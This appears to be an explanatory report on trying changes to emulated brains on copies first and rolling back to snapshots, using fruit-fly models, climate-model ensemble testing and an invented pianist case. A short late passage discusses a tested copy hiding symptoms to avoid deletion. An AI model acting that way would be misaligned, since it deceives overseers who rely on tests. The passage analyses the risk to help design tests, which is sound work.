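# Testing changes to an emulated brain on copies, and restoring earlier versions when they go wrong

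## Emulated brains and the idea of changing them safely

An emulated brain, often called an upload, is a human or animal brain run as software in enough detail that it behaves as the original would. Whoever controls the computer can copy such a brain, store it, and restart it from the stored record. The operators, or the emulated mind itself, could therefore try a change on a copy first. They could also keep the version from before the change and restore it if the change does harm.

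Nobody has emulated a human brain, so claims about changing one rest on arguments, and the measurements come from models of much smaller nervous systems, mainly the fruit fly's. We can still ask fairly precisely how each safeguard would work, what drawbacks it would have and where it would fail. The answers depend a good deal on exactly what someone changes and what they keep.

### What counts as an emulation

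*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts a distinction from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the field. A simulation matches a brain's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means. An emulation matches them by running through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's manner, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist would either contain the memory trace or report that there was none.

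They rate models on seven scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons covered, plasticity (how connections change with use) and neuromodulation (chemical signalling that alters how whole circuits respond). They call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons. A model that meets their minimum on these scales is only a candidate, and how faithful it is remains a separate, quantitative question.

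An operator can edit only what the software represents, so the emulation's level of detail also determines which changes are possible. Bradbury (1999), in *Uploads*, a message to a futurist mailing list, imagined three levels. The lowest tracks every atom in the brain, the middle one tracks genes and proteins, and the highest tracks only packets of information passing between cells. To remove nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that he linked to aggression, someone would delete the molecule itself at the lowest level, the genes and enzymes involved at the middle level, and the nitric oxide packets at the highest. He guessed that the higher levels would run faster but lose a little of the mind.

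### What a modification can alter

A modification is a deliberate change to an emulation's structure, parameters or running state. Being deliberate distinguishes it from ordinary learning, which often changes the same synapses. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) names drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes as interventions that altered emulation software could mimic. These interventions correspond roughly to different parts of the brain model.

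Most of these parts now have a real, if modest, example. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used the connectome of one female fruit fly, a map of which neurons connect and by how many synapses. They ran its 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses as a network of simple spiking units inside a simulated body. The network leaves out so much of the living fly that "model" is a better word for it than "emulation", but they changed it in several ways and measured what happened.

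Changing an emulated brain's wiring is comparable to surgery. The intact network steered the body to 95 percent of 32 odour sources in nine walled arenas. A version with a lesion in the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells, reached about 11 percent. The team also made a change no surgeon could make, reshuffling every neuron's partners while keeping its number of connections and their signs (excitatory or inhibitory). That version reached 18 percent.

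Many drugs would be imitated by changing synaptic strengths. In an emulated fly brain with every synapse at its original strength, an odour activated about 68 percent of the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body cells that encode smells, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a living fly. Minnick and colleagues scaled the output of one class of neuron in the antennal lobe, the first relay for smell, to 0.15 of its original strength, and the median over eight odours fell to 6.8 percent. This is only loosely comparable to a drug, because a drug acts on every receptor it fits, wherever the blood carries it, while an edit can be limited to one class of synapse. Imitating a drug faithfully would require an emulation detailed enough to include the receptors.

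A change can also target the properties of the cells themselves, such as which transmitter a neuron releases, how easily it fires, and how quickly it recovers. Genetic changes often act on these properties, and so do some drugs. In the fly network, a neuron's transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits its targets. The connectome's predictions had made some of the local neurons in the antennal lobe excitatory. When the team made them all inhibitory, without changing any connection or its size, the share of active Kenyon cells dropped from 68 to 1.4 percent.

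Running activity is the easiest part to overlook because it can be changed without altering the structure, much as electrical stimulation does. When the unscaled fly network started from silence, none of its Kenyon cells fired. A weak input from the smell receptors switched it on, and 67 percent of the cells kept firing after the team removed the input. The same network, with identical wiring and cells, can therefore be in two quite different states. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) suggested editing a human emulation's state to remove the neural effects of boredom and fatigue.

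Added modules have no close medical counterpart, except perhaps implants. Sotala uses "module" to mean a part of the mind that specialises in one kind of information. One of his examples, taken from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a "codic cortex" that would perceive computer code much as the visual cortex perceives objects, and would recognise two differently written programs as the same procedure. Additions to the fly have been much smaller. The connectome lacks the electrical synapses between the neuron that triggers the escape jump and a motor neuron, so Minnick and colleagues added one connection by hand on each side to represent them. The motor neuron began to respond when the connection was as strong as 104 ordinary synapses, and from 208 it matched the first neuron spike for spike. A working module would presumably need a vast number of such connections, and the rest of the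 brain would have to learn to use it.

Sotala discusses changes to motivation separately. These changes are special because a mind whose motives have been edited may judge the result by a different standard than it would have before. The methods are the same as for other changes, since an operator could alter a motive through synapses, cells or activity.

### The other terms, in an invented case

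Suppose a pianist's emulation has stage fright, and its operators want to weaken the synapses that carry alarm signals to the rest of the brain. They first take a snapshot, a stored record of the emulation's complete state at one moment, so that they can restart it from there. The snapshot has to include the emulation's activity at that moment as well as its structure. In the fly network, for example, a record of only the wiring and synaptic strengths would not show which of its two states the network was in.

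The operators start two more copies from the snapshot. The test copy receives the modification before the main version does. The control copy lives through the same week of concerts without the modification. Comparing the two lets the operators separate the effect of the modification from the effect of the week.

The test copy plays calmly, so in January the operators modify the main version, the one that carries on the pianist's life. By March, friends notice that it ignores every warning about money. This is a side-effect, an unintended change in thought, feeling, ability or values caused by the modification. The detection delay is the time between the modification and someone noticing the side-effect, here two months.

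The operators can now restore the emulation, also called rolling it back, by stopping the modified version and starting again from the January snapshot. The pianist would then lose everything since January, including a newly learned sonata and a new friendship. Selective reversal would undo only the modification and keep what the mind has learned since. It is more attractive but probably harder, because two months of learning may have built on the weakened synapses.

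Suppose, finally, that the pianist has also come to care less about playing well. A gradual change in what a mind cares about is called value drift, and it can come from a modification or from experience. Here the cause could be the edit or the two months of touring. Only a control copy that had been on the same tour could help the operators tell which, but they stopped theirs after a week.

### Two meanings of testing in simulation

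Advice to test a change "in simulation" can mean running a full copy of the emulation with the change made and watching what it does. It can also mean predicting the result without running a full copy, by using a surrogate model, which is a simpler model of the brain that needs less computation.

A full copy runs on the same software as the main version and starts from the same snapshot. Leaving aside chance events inside the software, a modification would therefore affect the main version in a given week just as it affects the copy in that week. The test may still miss harm that takes longer than a week to appear, or that arises only in circumstances the main version will meet and the copy did not.

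A surrogate model raises both of these doubts, because its users must still choose what period and circumstances to model. It also raises a doubt about accuracy. The model must respond to the change as the brain would, which is difficult because modifications move the brain outside the conditions in which the data used to fit the model were collected. The diary-trained language model fails for much the same reason when asked about something the diary never covered.

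The fly network provides a small measured example of a surrogate failing, although Minnick and colleagues did not present it as one. They silenced eleven types of excitatory local neuron in the antennal lobe, one type at a time, and measured how far each lowered the share of active Kenyon cells from its starting value of 68 percent. Adding up these reductions gives a crude surrogate for silencing several types together, and it takes almost no computation. For the three largest types, the sum predicts that 46 percent of the Kenyon cells stay active, but when the team ran the network with all three silenced, only 25 percent did. For all eleven types, the sum predicts 40 percent, but the run showed 3 percent. The individual measurements were correct, but the sum failed, presumably because the remaining types could keep the activity going when only one was missing. A serious surrogate would be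 much better than simple addition, but its users would still need a way to find out where it fails, and the full run is the obvious one.

The advantage of the full copy holds only when the patient is itself an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues mention clinicians who hope to use brain emulations to rapidly test neurological and psychiatric treatments. Because their patients would be biological, even a complete emulation would only be a model of a biological brain, and the clinicians would again need to know how accurate it is.

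### Where the idea came from

Yudkowsky (1999) proposed both safeguards in *>H*, a message sent on 26 March to the mailing list on which Bradbury also wrote. A correspondent had argued that a lone upload could not improve itself much because the brain is a huge mass of interconnected neural nets. Yudkowsky thought the brain's low-level workings would be even harder to understand, so he would start with the interfaces between brain modules, which might have a simpler format, and then add a module or replace one entirely. He would also reprogram the visual cortex to model neurons instead of light. He added, almost in passing, "I would make backups, and operate on a duplicate rather than myself." He did not say how long to watch the duplicate or what should happen to it afterwards.

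On 31 October of the same year, Bradbury separated the two ideas. He thought changes seemed fairly acceptable if they fell within the range of normal human variation or if researchers had already explored them in laboratory animals. For wilder ones, such as deleting all the mental processes of sleep, he advised keeping a backup copy. But he worried that somebody who forked himself, botched the reprogramming and tried again might each time be killing a person who was no longer quite him. So he wondered about forbidding forks altogether. The mind would instead make the change in place and save all the later state information needed to undo it, as a database program does so that it can roll back a transaction. The record would have to cover everything and everyone the mind dealt with in the meantime. Since storage is finite, the mind would eventually have to commit to the new state or return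 to the old one. Bradbury wanted the return to happen automatically unless the mind consciously committed, so that nobody could stay locked in a psychotic state.

Unlike Yudkowsky's precaution, Bradbury's doesn't require a second running mind, but it puts the only mind at risk. Later authors mostly followed Yudkowsky. Shulman extended the use of copies into a research method that could involve thousands or millions of them. Sotala repeated the proposal and warned that some modifications might cause long-term problems that nobody foresees.

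### How far brain emulation has come

Work on small animals has gone furthest. Zanichelli and colleagues counted about ten connectomes of the worm *C. elegans* and complete ones for the adult fruit fly. They found no recording in any animal that captured more than 90 percent of the neurons at once. The closest captured about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and roughly half the neurons in the worm. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, its model covered over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and drove a virtual body. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) reported that the company's chief executive claimed 91 percent behavioural accuracy. Zanichelli and colleagues give the same score for the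 older brain model he had used, but for predictions that involved no body. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, neuroscientists objected that Eon had combined existing models of brain and body and apparently had no model of the nerve cord that links them. Carboncopies, a foundation concerned with brain emulation, called for careful definitions and agreed success criteria. The network of Minnick and colleagues, from October, does include the nerve cord, though it lacks electrical synapses and the background activity of a living brain. Other groups are working on the same problem. *The cyborg fly* (2026), a November preprint that concedes in its subtitle that coordination "needs stand-ins", cites five works from that year on running fly or worm nervous systems in software.

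No human emulation exists, and work on mammals is far behind work on the fly. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain that Zanichelli and colleagues list is one cubic millimetre of cortex with some 120,000 neurons. In a human sample of about the same size, proofreaders had fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons. Teams have run networks of nearly human size on large computer clusters, but these were feasibility tests with simplified neurons and wiring that was not copied from an actual person. According to a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, described in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, the main obstacle is measurement more than computing power. Electron microscopy generally needs fixed tissue, so it is poorly suited to mapping a living person's brain repeatedly as it changes. The Transmitter's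 *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported in November on a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and on doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. Unless such a model also reproduced the brain's internal causes, it would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, though it might one day serve as a surrogate model for testing. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a co-author of the 2025 survey finds it plausible that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades, though not within the next few years.

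## Trying a change on copies first

Shulman and Sotala, who later took up Yudkowsky's precaution, imagined testing on a very large scale. In Shulman's scheme, the operators would teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test them, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. They could test changes to the software in the same way. He expects most such changes to leave a copy cognitively impaired or mentally ill and a few to make it more productive, so the scheme works only if the operators can delete the failures and use the freed computing power for new attempts. Sotala adds that each copy could be tested intensively over an extended period. He would delete the copies that the change harmed and also those it made no difference to. Whether it is morally acceptable to treat copies this way is a separate question.

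Neither author sets out a protocol. The mass copying, the tests and the deletions come from their work. This report reconstructs the other steps from how people already test drugs and climate models: writing down the intended effect, running unmodified control copies, matching the inputs and setting rules for the decision. The pianist with stage fright can serve as the patient.

### Before the copies start

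The operators first write down what the modification should change, by how much, and what it should leave alone. Weakening the pianist's alarm synapses should reduce its dread before a concert, perhaps by half, without affecting how it reacts to a real fire, what it remembers, how well it plays or how much it cares about playing. Without such a list, nobody could say which changes count as side-effects, and after the trial the operators would be tempted to describe an unwelcome change as part of the plan.

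They then take the snapshot. Its timing matters because, as Shulman points out, human performance varies a lot with fatigue, distraction and boredom. A modification that is harmless to a rested pianist might harm an exhausted one, so testing on several snapshots from different days would be fairer than testing on one. The operators also have to decide whether to pause the main version during the test. Pausing it means it loses that time, but if it keeps running, it will no longer be quite the mind they tested by the time they modify it.

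The operators start test copies and control copies from the snapshot and try to give both the same inputs, such as the same rooms, concerts and letters. The inputs diverge as soon as one copy turns down an engagement that another accepts. The operators can still hold constant the starting situation and the rules by which the surroundings respond, and they can run occasional scripted tests in which every copy meets exactly the same thing.

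If the copies run fast, finding them company is also a problem. A copy of the pianist running at 100 times human speed would experience an hour's conversation with a biological friend as 100 hours. Its companions would therefore have to be software too, either other emulations, which would add to the cost, or simpler stand-ins, which would make the trial less like real life.

### What to test

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes a battery of tests to measure how closely an emulation matches the person it came from, so that its makers can decide how much biological detail to include. Operators could use much the same tests to compare a modified copy with an unmodified one.

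Some tests in the battery measure the network itself: how often neurons fire, how the intervals between spikes vary, how strongly neurons' spike counts correlate, whether patterns repeat, and how the network responds to outside stimuli. These measurements can reveal software faults. For example, neurons begin to fire in artificial synchrony if the simulation's time steps are too large. But Linssen and Koene warn that spike measurements are hard to interpret, because nobody yet has a general way to tell what spikes mean.

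The rest of the battery comes from psychology. An N-back test measures working memory by having the subject watch a series of letters and respond when the current one matches the one N places earlier. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures how flexibly someone changes strategy when the feedback changes, and the Tower of London measures planning. Other tests cover language, movement, attention and social understanding. Linssen and Koene add personal tests, such as recalling particular memories and performing in one's own profession. The pianist might have to name a childhood teacher and play a sonata from memory.

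This list is less useful for testing what a mind cares about. Shulman, who wanted to find copies with trustworthy motives, suggests exhaustive psychological testing, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software. A staged situation seems the most useful of these for the pianist. If the operators sent every copy a convincing fake letter from its bank in the first week, they might notice the carelessness about money within days, whereas the pianist's friends took two months.

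A good test has to be reliable, giving consistent results no matter who administers it or when. It also has to be valid, measuring what it is meant to measure and predicting what happens outside the test. Linssen and Koene mention that people sometimes fake, exaggerate or answer carelessly, and that test designers can build in checks for this. A person who solves the same puzzle twice usually does better the second time. Copies would avoid this problem, because the operators could give the same puzzle to a copy fresh from the snapshot and to another that has lived with the modification for a year, and neither would have seen it before.

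A higher score can be a sign that a change had unintended effects. Linssen and Koene want their tests to measure how closely an emulation matches the original person, so the emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic too. If the pianist's test copies suddenly excel at mental arithmetic and the designers did not plan this, they should find out what the modification did.

No standard battery of tests exists. Linssen and Koene find it unclear which tests are necessary, which overlap and what score would be good enough, and they think even a comprehensive battery would be necessary but not sufficient. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a similar gap for brain models in general. ZAPBench, one of the most advanced benchmarks they know of, is far from able to judge two years of a person's life. It gives a model 10 seconds of recorded activity from a larval zebrafish and tests how well the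 model predicts the next 30 seconds for over 70,000 neurons.

### Comparing with control copies

One control copy isn't enough to separate the effect of a modification from the effect of time passing, because two unmodified copies also diverge.

Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, measured how quickly two runs from the same state diverge in a detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the model's complete state and resumed it twice, changing only the random numbers that decide chance events, such as whether a synapse releases its transmitter when a spike arrives. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs were more than half as far apart as in runs that had never shared a starting state. By about 400 milliseconds, the shared starting state no longer had a statistically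 detectable effect.

Giving both copies the same random numbers would probably not stop them from diverging. In a similar test, Nolte and colleagues made the chance events deterministic and injected one extra spike into one neuron. The two runs still diverged, though more slowly. Even a current so weak that it moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually produced a similar divergence. A network that behaves this way is called chaotic. *Philosophy of the Spike* explains that nearby states of a chaotic system separate quickly, so its distant future is unpredictable in practice even when every step is deterministic.

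Almost any modification of a brain would disturb it more than one extra spike does. Within a second or so, a test copy's detailed activity would probably be unrelated to its control's, even if the modification had no effect that mattered. A difference between two copies is therefore not evidence of a side effect. The operators need to know how much unmodified copies differ from one another, which requires running several.

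The divergence has limits. When Nolte and colleagues fed their model spike trains recorded while an animal's whiskers moved, the overall response was almost identical from run to run, and a small group of neurons fired at nearly the same times in each run. Even without such input, most neurons' spike counts varied much less than they would have if the neurons fired at random. *Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits* describes the same combination in recordings from living cortex, where firing is irregular but responses to stimuli are consistent. Operators should therefore compare measures that stay stable among control copies, such as firing rates, test scores and habits. No one knows how far a human emulation's scores would spread over two years of separate life, since the rat model covers only a tiny piece of cortex for seconds.

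Climate modellers already work this way, because their models are chaotic too and they change the code constantly. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (Altuntas, Baker and colleagues, 2025) explains that if two versions of a model cannot give identical results, scientists have to work out whether a difference comes from an error or from the model's natural variability.

The usual solution is an ensemble of control runs. *HECT* (Dalmasso, Vincent and colleagues, 2020) describes how this works for the Community Earth System Model, a program of about 1.5 million lines. Its developers ran a trusted version 350 times, each time changing the starting temperatures by something on the order of 10⁻¹⁴. They then run the modified version, usually fewer than five times, and it passes if its results fall within the spread of the trusted version's results.

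Each run produces about 1.7 billion numbers, so the developers average every variable over the globe and look only at the last time step. A local change can disappear in the average. Dalmasso and colleagues therefore proposed training a classifier, a program that learns to tell runs of the modified model from trusted ones. Let r(x) be its estimate of the probability that run x came from the modified model, and let π be the share of all runs that really did. Their test statistic is the average over all runs of

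(r(x) − π)².

If the two kinds of run are indistinguishable, the classifier can do no better than guess π every time, and the average is close to zero. The developers would calculate the average repeatedly for new batches of trusted runs to learn how large it gets by chance. The proposal included a plan for experiments but no results yet. It would suit emulations well, because a classifier given scores, behaviour and network activity could reveal a side-effect that nobody had thought to list.

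A failed test on copies would not necessarily reveal the cause. According to *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018), finding out why one version of a climate model had failed took data analysis, knowledge of climate science, experience with the code and intuition in equal measure. Operators may similarly reject a change to an emulated brain without ever learning why it failed.

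### Accepting, rejecting or extending

An invented example shows why the operators need many copies. Suppose 300 control copies and 300 test copies of the pianist take a test of how cautious they are with money. The control copies average 50 points with a standard deviation of 8, and the test copies average 46 with the same standard deviation. With only one copy of each kind, the two scores would typically differ by about 11 points through chance alone, so the operators couldn't detect a drop of 4. With 300 of each, the typical chance difference between the averages is only about 0.65 points. The drop of 4 is six times that, so the modification almost certainly makes the pianist less cautious. The drop may still not matter, since many unmodified copies score below 46.

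A long battery of tests produces false alarms. If the operators use 100 separate measures and flag any difference that chance would produce one time in 20, they should expect about five flags from a modification that does nothing. To check those flags, they can start fresh copies from the same snapshot and repeat only the flagged measures, whereas drug researchers would have to recruit new patients.

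Modifications that seem to succeed need a second trial as much as those that seem to fail, including in Shulman's generations of ever better copies. If someone tries 1,000 useless modifications on one copy each and keeps the highest scorer, that copy will probably score about three standard deviations above average by luck.

The operators should set the rules for the decision before the trial produces results. They might accept the modification if stage fright falls by the stated amount and every other difference stays within preset limits. They might reject it if serious harm is clearly more common among the test copies. Otherwise they extend the trial, for instance if a difference was small but still growing on the last day.

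### Three hundred runs without a failure

Good averages can hide a rare disaster. Suppose the operators define failure as a complete mental breakdown, and none of the 300 test copies has one in two subjective years. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If each copy fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The largest p that would still give this result at least 5 percent of the time is

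1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1 percent.

If none of n copies fails, the upper limit on the failure rate with 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this formula for n independent patients. A common approximation is 3/n, the "rule of three", which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says regulators also require in drug safety. With 30 copies the limit would be almost 10 percent, and with 3,000 about 0.1 percent.

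*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads "no events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. For the pianist, the 1 percent covers only breakdowns that the tests can detect within two years, not slow or hidden side-effects.

The calculation also assumes that unmodified pianists hardly ever break down, but over two years some of them might. If 6 of 300 control copies and 9 of 300 test copies broke down, the operators could not tell whether the modification had contributed, because chance often produces a gap of that size. They would need several times as many copies to find out.

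The weakest assumption is that the copies' outcomes are independent. If the software contained no chance events and every test copy received identical inputs, all 300 would have exactly the same thoughts and experiences for the two years. The operators would have a single observation repeated 300 times, and with n = 1 the formula gives an upper limit of 95 percent, which is almost useless.

Adding random numbers makes the copies diverge, but they may still share the same circumstances. Suppose the operators write ten different life programmes, with different tours, illnesses and quarrels, and give each to 30 copies. If the modification always does harm in certain circumstances and never in others, the trial contains at most ten independent observations. The upper limit is then 26 percent.

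A sensible design would pair each test copy with a control copy that shares its snapshot and programme, and would use different snapshots and programmes for different pairs. The operators could then still compare like with like, and the 300 test copies would come closer to being 300 separate observations.

The 300 copies would still all be the same pianist. This helps operators who want to modify only this pianist, because the copies are a sample of its own possible futures, and they would learn less from a trial on 300 strangers. But for anyone who wants to use the modification on a violinist, the 300 copies provide little more evidence than a single patient would. Shulman expected some changes to depend on the idiosyncrasies of the mind in the experiment and others to work on unrelated emulations. Operators could learn which kind a given change is only by testing it on several minds.

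### What the trial would cost

At 100 times human speed, two subjective years take 7.3 days. Estimates of the computing power needed per emulation differ enormously. Sotala quotes Sandberg and Bostrom's most likely range for running a human emulation in real time, 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOPS (floating-point operations per second). At the lower figure, running 300 copies at that speed requires 300 × 100 × 10¹⁸ = 3 × 10²² FLOPS.

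For comparison, Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical peak of Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 chips, at over 10²⁰ FLOPS in low-precision arithmetic. The figures below use exactly 10²⁰ FLOPS.

| | If one real-time emulation needs 10¹⁸ FLOPS | If it needs 10²⁵ FLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| Power for 300 copies at 100 times human speed | 3 × 10²² FLOPS | 3 × 10²⁹ FLOPS |
| Clusters like Colossus to finish in a week | 300 | 3 billion |
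| Time on one such cluster | 6 years | 60 million years |

The trial would be very expensive at the lower figure and infeasible at the upper one. Adding an equal number of control copies would double the computing required, although the operators could use the same controls to judge many modifications made from the same snapshots. They could also run the copies more slowly. At human speed, 300 copies would need only three such clusters at the lower figure, but the trial would last two years.

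Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which limits how much adding processors can speed up an emulation. If a fraction f of a program can run in parallel, n processors make it 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times faster. To run 100 times faster than real time just by adding processors, more than 99 percent of the emulation's work would have to be parallel. The brain is massively parallel, so this may be possible, but the processors also have to exchange data.

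Memory may be the tighter constraint. Zanichelli and colleagues report that processing power has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. The lowest storage estimate they quote from Sandberg and Bostrom is 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 0.6 petabytes. Keeping that much in fast memory for each of 300 copies would take about 35 supercomputers like El Capitan, which has 5.4 petabytes.

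Both ends of the computing estimate could be wrong too. The full range in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap is 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOPS, depending on how much biological detail matters. Zanichelli and colleagues' simplified estimates imply that a cluster on the scale of Colossus could run one human brain, but the estimates leave out the long-term changes in synapses that underlie learning. An emulation without those changes couldn't form new memories, so watching it for two years would be of little use.

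### Starting outside the core of cognition

Since every trial is expensive and most modifications will probably fail, the order of the trials matters. A cautious emulation could start by upgrading its hardware with faster processors, more memory and better connections. Next it could add outside tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, and leave changes to the basic workings of its thought until last. By then it would have experience with small changes, and the tools might have made it better at checking large ones. Yudkowsky's plan to begin with the interfaces between brain modules was cautious in a similar way.

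Changes of this kind are also easier to test. Altuntas and colleagues distinguish modifications that should not change a climate model's conclusions, such as a new compiler or new hardware, from "answer-changing" ones, such as an added physical process. After a hardware change, the developers only have to check whether they can tell the new results from the old ones. If they can, something is wrong. When they add a physical process, they expect the results to differ, and someone has to judge whether they differ in the right way. Moving the pianist to new processors is like the hardware change. Weakening its alarm synapses is meant to change its behavior, so the operators need their list of intended effects to judge the results.

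The boundary between the core and what lies outside it isn't sharp. An error in the software that connects a new processor could disable the whole mind, though people outside could presumably put the old part back. A large increase in speed might change someone's character simply because everybody else would seem to stand still. A pianist with a built-in search engine may stop trying to remember things. Changes outside the core should therefore also be tried on a copy first, though perhaps for less time.

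### Proof instead of trial

Sotala mentions a less experimental approach, which he traces to Yudkowsky, in which a mind could try to prove formally that a proposed change would preserve its goals. A valid proof would cover every situation it describes, including those that no copy had encountered. This approach would need no copies, so it would avoid both the 1 percent limit and the moral questions about deletion.

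Altuntas and colleagues explain how such proofs work for ordinary software. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, then uses logic to show that if certain conditions hold before a piece of code runs, certain others will hold afterwards. They recommend this for climate models because, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed, tests can reveal errors but can never prove that there are none. In their own demonstration, they verified only the correction of one bug in the part of an ocean model that handles mixing. Existing tools often restrict what a model may express to keep the computation feasible, and many climate routines have no theory from which to derive the right answer.

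It would be much harder to prove that a change to an emulated brain preserves its goals. Such a proof requires someone to state the goals in terms of the program, which the designers of an artificial mind might be able to do. Sotala notes that they could build the mind to be easy to understand and modify, and that it might even read its own design documents. A neural network that learned its behaviour from data, rather than having its goals specified by designers, may not share this advantage. A brain has no design documents, and nobody can point to the synapses that make a pianist care about playing well. A proof would first need a theory that connects such goals to the state of the brain's neurons.

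A usable theory of that kind may never exist. Sotala reports an argument by Richard Loosemore that it may be impossible to derive the behaviour of a whole mind mathematically from the rules of its parts. If so, minds could still improve themselves, but only by systematically exploring related designs, so operators would still have to try changes on copies.

Proof could still help with the software that runs and edits the emulation. The operators might prove that their editing program changes only the synapses on its list, or that new hardware computes the same equations as the old. Altuntas and colleagues cite similar work on proving that sequential and parallel versions of numerical programs are equivalent. If a test copy then started to ignore its bank, the operators could rule out a faulty edit, but they would still have needed the copy to find out that a correct edit has this effect.

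## What a test can miss

### Harm that begins after the trial

Suppose weakening the pianist's alarm synapses does no harm for three years and then causes a breakdown in every copy. A two-year trial would end without a breakdown, whether the operators ran one copy or a million. It would end the same way if the change were harmless, so the operators would have no evidence about the third year.

Researchers sometimes add up the time all their subjects spent under observation, so 300 copies observed for two years would count as 600 copy-years. This total is meaningful if the risk is the same every year, but misleading if damage builds up slowly or appears only later in life. A two-year trial can't show which kind of risk the operators face.

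Some genes are beneficial early in life and harmful later. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, describe the ε4 variant of the apolipoprotein E gene, which lowers the incidence of diarrhoea in childhood and may protect the developing nervous system, but raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease in middle age. A ten-year trial in young children would find the benefits and miss the Alzheimer's. Large trials can also miss harms. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, point out that health authorities, often relying on large clinical trials, have promoted diets, drugs and therapies that later turned out to be damaging.

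Running the copies faster would shorten the wait for harm that takes years to appear. At 100 times human speed, 30 subjective years take about 110 days. But operators may find it easier to run more copies than to speed them up. As Sotala points out, recent gains in computing power have come increasingly from processors working in parallel, and Amdahl's law limits how much these can speed up a single mind. The extra processors could still run more copies, but that would not help reveal harm that appears late.

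Operators can't count on calculating a later state without running the steps in between, either. For some processes, the only way to find the state after a million steps is to carry out all million, and the development of a mind may be one of these processes. A surrogate model that skipped steps would still have to account for the slow processes behind the late harm, which are poorly understood. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen writes in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that scientists have some grasp of what happens in a neuron within a second, but that nobody knows much about processes that take more than five seconds.

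A better precaution is to keep the trial running after the main version receives the change. If the test copies are two years ahead and continue at the same speed as the main version, a breakdown in their third year happens during the main version's first, which gives the operators two years to act. This works only as long as somebody pays for the copies and their lives still resemble the main version's.

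Operators could also make the change temporary. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that doctors might one day add the ε4 variant for its early benefits, then remove or silence it later in life. If undoing the edit is safe, the pianist's operators could do so before the main version has lived with it longer than any copy has.

### What the test world leaves out

The pianist's test copies play to simulated audiences, spend money that is worthless outside the trial and can't ruin anybody's career. If the modification makes the pianist reckless only when in control of something important, such as an orchestra's budget, a trial that never gives a copy such control won't reveal the problem.

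Testing more copies makes rare situations more likely to come up, but only if the designers included them in the test world. If the test world can produce an event that happens to a person once in 20 years, about 30 of 300 copies would experience it within two years.

Even a simple test world takes work to build. In the comments on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), which discusses one researcher's plan to scan and run a human brain, a sceptic argued that to stay sane, an upload would need the illusion of a body and of comprehensible, stimulating surroundings. He guessed that these would add 50 percent to the computing. People who are almost completely paralysed can remain sane and communicate, so a crude body might be enough to keep an upload sane, but tests in it would still miss some side-effects. For example, a modification that disturbs appetite may have no visible effect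 in a body that never gets hungry.

A copy may also realise that it is in a test. If the operators took the snapshot after the pianist agreed to the trial, the copies would remember agreeing. If the copies run fast, slow replies from biological friends would also reveal the trial. A copy that suspects a test may behave as it thinks the operators want, and if they plan to delete the failures, it has a strong reason to hide its symptoms. The control copies would suspect a test too, so the comparison would remain fair in one respect. But if both groups behave unusually well, the difference between them will look smaller than it would in ordinary life.

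The operators could try to make life during a test feel the same to the emulation as life outside one. If the main version already lives among other emulations in a software world, they could copy much of that world for the test. They could also occasionally stage tests for the main version, so that it can't tell which situations are real. A copy that behaves well only when it suspects a test would then have reason to keep behaving well after the trial.

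Real power is much harder to imitate. Operators who give a test copy control of a real budget will learn how it behaves, but if it behaves badly, it will harm real people. The practical compromise is probably to restore the main version's responsibilities gradually after a modification, starting with those where a mistake would do little harm.

### Values have no agreed test

Psychologists can measure working memory with an N-back test, but they have no comparable test for how much someone cares about music. Choices are an imperfect guide to values because they also depend on beliefs and abilities. If an emulated pianist practises less after a modification, it may have stopped caring about playing, or it may simply learn faster. The operators can ask it, but if its values have changed, it may sincerely approve of the change.

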